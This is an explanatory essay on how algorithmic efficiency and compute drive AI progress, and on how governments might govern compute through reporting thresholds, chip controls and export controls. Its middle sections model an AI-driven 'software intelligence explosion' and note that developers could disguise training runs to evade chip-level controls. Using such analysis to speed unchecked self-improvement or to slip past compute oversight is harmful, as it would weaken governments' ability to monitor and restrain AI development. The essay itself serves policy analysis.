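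A single test can't cover a long period, because old models get nothing right on hard tests and new models get nearly everything right on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability C to training compute F:

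C = k log F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of about six each year.

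| Estimate | Subject | Compute needed halves every | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Images | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Images | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Language | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests | under 5 months | 6× |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two generations of Llama give gains of 5× and 4× a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The method probably also counts some gains from inference compute as algorithmic progress, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and reasoning at length takes extra compute each time someone uses the model.

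### Effective compute

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth have to come from logarithms: log 6 ÷ log 24 is 0.56, so algorithms supply 56% and compute 44%. The split depends on which efficiency estimate one believes:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms |
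| --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 4× | 0% |
| 2.8× | 11× | 43% |
| 6× | 24× | 56% |
| 50× | 200× | 74% |

"Algorithms" is a loose name for this share, because it includes better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by experiment. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms may therefore have come from better collection and filtering of web pages.

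The two gains multiply to 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and the labs' secret methods, which accounts for some of the difference. They also trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, which may account for just as much.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Suppose the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that moves from the old design at the smaller scale to the new design at the larger one gains 400,000-fold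 in effective compute. If it changes the design first, the new algorithm contributes a factor of 1.1 and the extra compute about 364,000. If it adds the compute first, the compute contributes 100,000 and the algorithm 4. The total is the same either way, and the data provide no basis for choosing which order to use when dividing the credit.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that language algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and published results on individual improvements, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with compute.

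Ho and colleagues concede that their equation keeps k constant, which assumes an improvement is worth the same at every scale, and that they lacked the data to test this. The 56% figure is therefore best read as describing a period when compute was also growing fast. It doesn't imply that effective compute would still grow sixfold a year if training runs stopped getting bigger. Davidson thinks the distortion is small for AI companies that measure their progress every few months, since their scale changes little in between. But he is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

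### Leading models with smaller training runs

Anthropic has not followed the 2022 trend of training compute doubling every six months. Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Nine doublings from PaLM's release in April 2022 would give about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a tenth of that amount. Kaplan disclosed this in December, and backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

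Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run. The sixfold estimate makes this plausible, since at that rate 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of late 2024.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Nesov said in reply to backslashN that they may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Even that would be well below the trend. It would also fit a 2025 note to the writer Ethan Mollick, reproduced by Simon Willison, in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

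The industry's largest training run kept up with the trend for a while. If compute had doubled every six months after PaLM, the largest run would have used about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 used twice that. But according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. By 2025, the size of the final training run had become a poor guide to which company had the best model.

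Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research and development, because Anthropic needs huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company's total spending on compute is growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. Much of that money goes into finding methods that keep the final training runs small, so a forecaster who counts only the FLOP of those runs will credit algorithms with progress that took a great deal of compute to find.

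## Takeoff speed and compute governance

Anthropic keeps its final training runs small and spends heavily on compute for research. This raises the question, for both forecasters and governments, of whether better algorithms can replace compute or whether researchers need compute to find them. If researchers need it, AI can improve only about as fast as companies add chips, and a government that controls chips has some control over AI. If algorithms can replace compute, AI could improve very quickly on existing chips, and controlling chips would achieve much less.

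### The software feedback loop

The last chapter of the March 2023 episode covers takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one months or less. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the case for a fast takeoff usually depends on software.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop. AI systems take over research work, which gives a company a larger and faster research workforce. That workforce finds better algorithms, which make the next AI systems more capable and let the company run more of them on the same chips. The team, which includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, estimates that one leading developer's compute could already run the equivalent of millions of top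 researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's.

The loop speeds up only if better algorithms enlarge the workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists write this as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The returns to research, r, equal λ/(1 − φ). Roughly, each doubling of research effort eventually produces r doublings in algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1.2, twice the workforce makes algorithms 2.3 times as efficient, which supports 2.3 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, efficiency rises only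 1.7-fold and the loop fades out.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at these values, once AI does all the research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that r is very uncertain and that the calculation assumes no other bottleneck.

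### Whether experiments limit the loop

Compute is the most obvious bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers and bought no more chips, each AI would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments as each human had.

Good ideas can also go unnoticed in small experiments. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, appeared in 2019. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit was not obvious. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* recounts that it became important only as models grew. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from changes like this. If so, algorithmic progress would slow once compute stopped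 growing.

Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn more from small models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas will work.

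In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute is a good substitute for researchers' labour, labs should have shifted strongly towards it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which labs increase compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute can replace each other fairly well. If it is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other.

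The answer depends on what counts as an input to research:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute input | FLOP used for research | Number of experiments near the size of the largest training run |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10, statistically the same as 0 |
| Condition for a software explosion | φ + λ > 1 | φ > 1 |

The condition for Model 1 is the same as r > 1, so an explosion is possible. The condition for Model 2, φ > 1, is much harder to meet. It would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce explosive progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

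The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab and year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the labs spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The disagreement about takeoff therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which only the labs know.

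### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's 18 November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain some of the rise. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

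These figures show AI replacing researchers' labour, but takeoff speed depends on how much that labour achieves without more chips. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments on average in August, but the compute available to them had also grown substantially, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) cautioned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with such measures.

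METR spent 11 weeks studying the same problem at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

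Training compute leaves out experiments, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more compute for them to use. He takes a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and research compute grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that to METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is under half. One could still credit AI with the rest, since the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster. But a government that limited research compute, as Tadepalli favours, would remove that part of the gain.

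Greenblatt's weights also make a fast takeoff less likely. With compute fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows, so acceleration requires 0.55 × r > 1. This means r must exceed about 1.8, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's range.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each one-point rise in AI capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, must increase research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. The threshold is about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by 2.4, and a 15% gain multiplies it by 4. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has been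 rising, so recursive self-improvement could become self-sustaining in the near future.

This evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research but that compute still limits the gain. However, most of that compute no longer goes to the final training run, which matters for any government that wants to regulate AI through compute.

### Why govern compute

The Future of Life Institute's chapter list for the companion episode of 6 April 2023 begins with AI risk and reasons to focus on compute. The next three chapters cover monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute, and together last 22 and a half minutes. Shorter chapters follow on compute as a bottleneck, the US and China, and unintended consequences, and the last is called "Will AI be like nuclear energy?"

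Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case in full. They argue that four properties make chips easier to govern than the other inputs:

- Chips are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- They are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object. Anyone who has a copy of some data or an algorithm can make another.
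- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and hours of use, but nobody has a comparable unit for ideas.
- They come from very few suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so a government can reach most of the supply by regulating a few companies.

These properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer compute towards uses they favour and enforce rules. For instance, a government could require cloud companies to report large training runs, or give academics access to chips. The team also warns that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommends exempting small-scale computing.

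Heim told Wiblin and Harris that this would affect few companies. In 2023 he thought fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Cloud providers generally can't see what customers do on their machines, but they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and Heim thought this information was already very useful.

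He was much less sure about building controls into the chips. Nvidia once programmed its gaming cards to slow down when they recognised the distinctive pattern of memory use involved in mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit worked until Nvidia accidentally published software that disabled it. AI training would be harder to recognise because it has no single pattern, and developers could change their programs to disguise it.

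### Wiblin's objection

Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, accepted that compute controls could work for a few years but doubted they would last. OpenAI had spent over $100 million on GPT-4, and Wiblin asked when somebody could train an equally good model for $100,000.

Heim assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every year and price-performance every two years. At those rates, the cost falls 2.8-fold a year and a thousandfold drop takes just under seven years, though Heim said seven to eight. He expected it to take longer in practice, because ideas may get harder to find and labs had stopped publishing their methods. Memory had also improved more slowly than calculating speed, so small developers would need many chips just to hold a large model.

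Heim's efficiency figure came from image recognition. Later estimates for language models are higher, which makes the problem look more urgent. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold each year and price-performance grows 49%, the thousandfold drop in cost takes a little under five years. With the sixfold gain it takes just over three, so training GPT-4 would cost $100,000 in 2026. That probably overstates what an amateur can do, since the sixfold figure describes leading developers, whose best methods are secret. But as Wiblin mentioned, amateurs can take a shortcut by training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

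Heim's main reply was that efficiency helps the largest developers too. He analysed this with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If a dollar buys three times as much effective compute as it did a year earlier, a group with $1 million can train a model that would have cost $3 million. This *access effect* spreads existing capabilities to more people. A company with $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $3 billion, which is the *performance effect*. The company still has a thousand times as much effective compute as the group, and it reaches any new capability first.

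Heim hoped that governments and responsible companies could use this lead to defend against weaker models held by people who might misuse them. He thought controlling compute would give a few more years to prepare. Wiblin estimated that such control could work for five to ten years in total.

This reply shows why the largest developers are likely to stay ahead, but a lead does not always make defence possible. Heim acknowledged that some kinds of attack give the attacker a big advantage. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. A government with a better model would still face that difference. Heim's hope seems more realistic in computer security, where both sides can act at the speed of software.

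### Training compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which developers have special duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 billion parameters, and 10^26 is enough for about 900 billion.

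Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but they are expensive and need a finished model. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and to base any further requirements on the results.

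Better algorithms make the filter less effective. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2024 would need about 3 × 10^24 two years later, which is below even the European threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, while Grok 4 was well above it. Inference compute causes a similar problem, because the extra compute a reasoning model uses for each answer does not count as training compute.

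Heim and Koessler's proposal deals well with harmless models above the compute threshold, since a closer look will clear them, but it misses dangerous models below the threshold because nobody examines them. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but lowering it sixfold a year would soon bring in small companies and universities. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strongest reporting and auditing rules to companies whose systems are best at AI research, whatever their training compute. They also want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. This would show regulators the compute that thresholds miss and provide the data that Whitfill and Wu lacked.

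### Export controls

The United States relies on chips most directly in its policy towards China, to which it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. When DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that compute no longer mattered and that the controls were therefore pointless.

Heim disagreed. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (Heim, 2025), a talk to engineers and policy researchers that May, he called DeepSeek's progress "fairly predictable" and said people had drawn the wrong lesson from it, though he admitted he might be biased because he works on compute. The performance effect supports his view, because if DeepSeek could do more with 2,000 chips, a company with 100,000 could use the same methods. He also urged the engineers to work on verification, meaning technical ways to check what AI companies and other countries do with their chips,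 so that agreements on AI would not depend on trust.

Chinese developers remain short of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which describes how a shortage makes experiments harder to run. Some Chinese labs got around the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. In his 2025 talk Heim mentioned a proposed bill on location verification, meaning checks that chips stay out of places where the government does not want them. Such checks alone would not catch a company that rents chips in a country where they are allowed.
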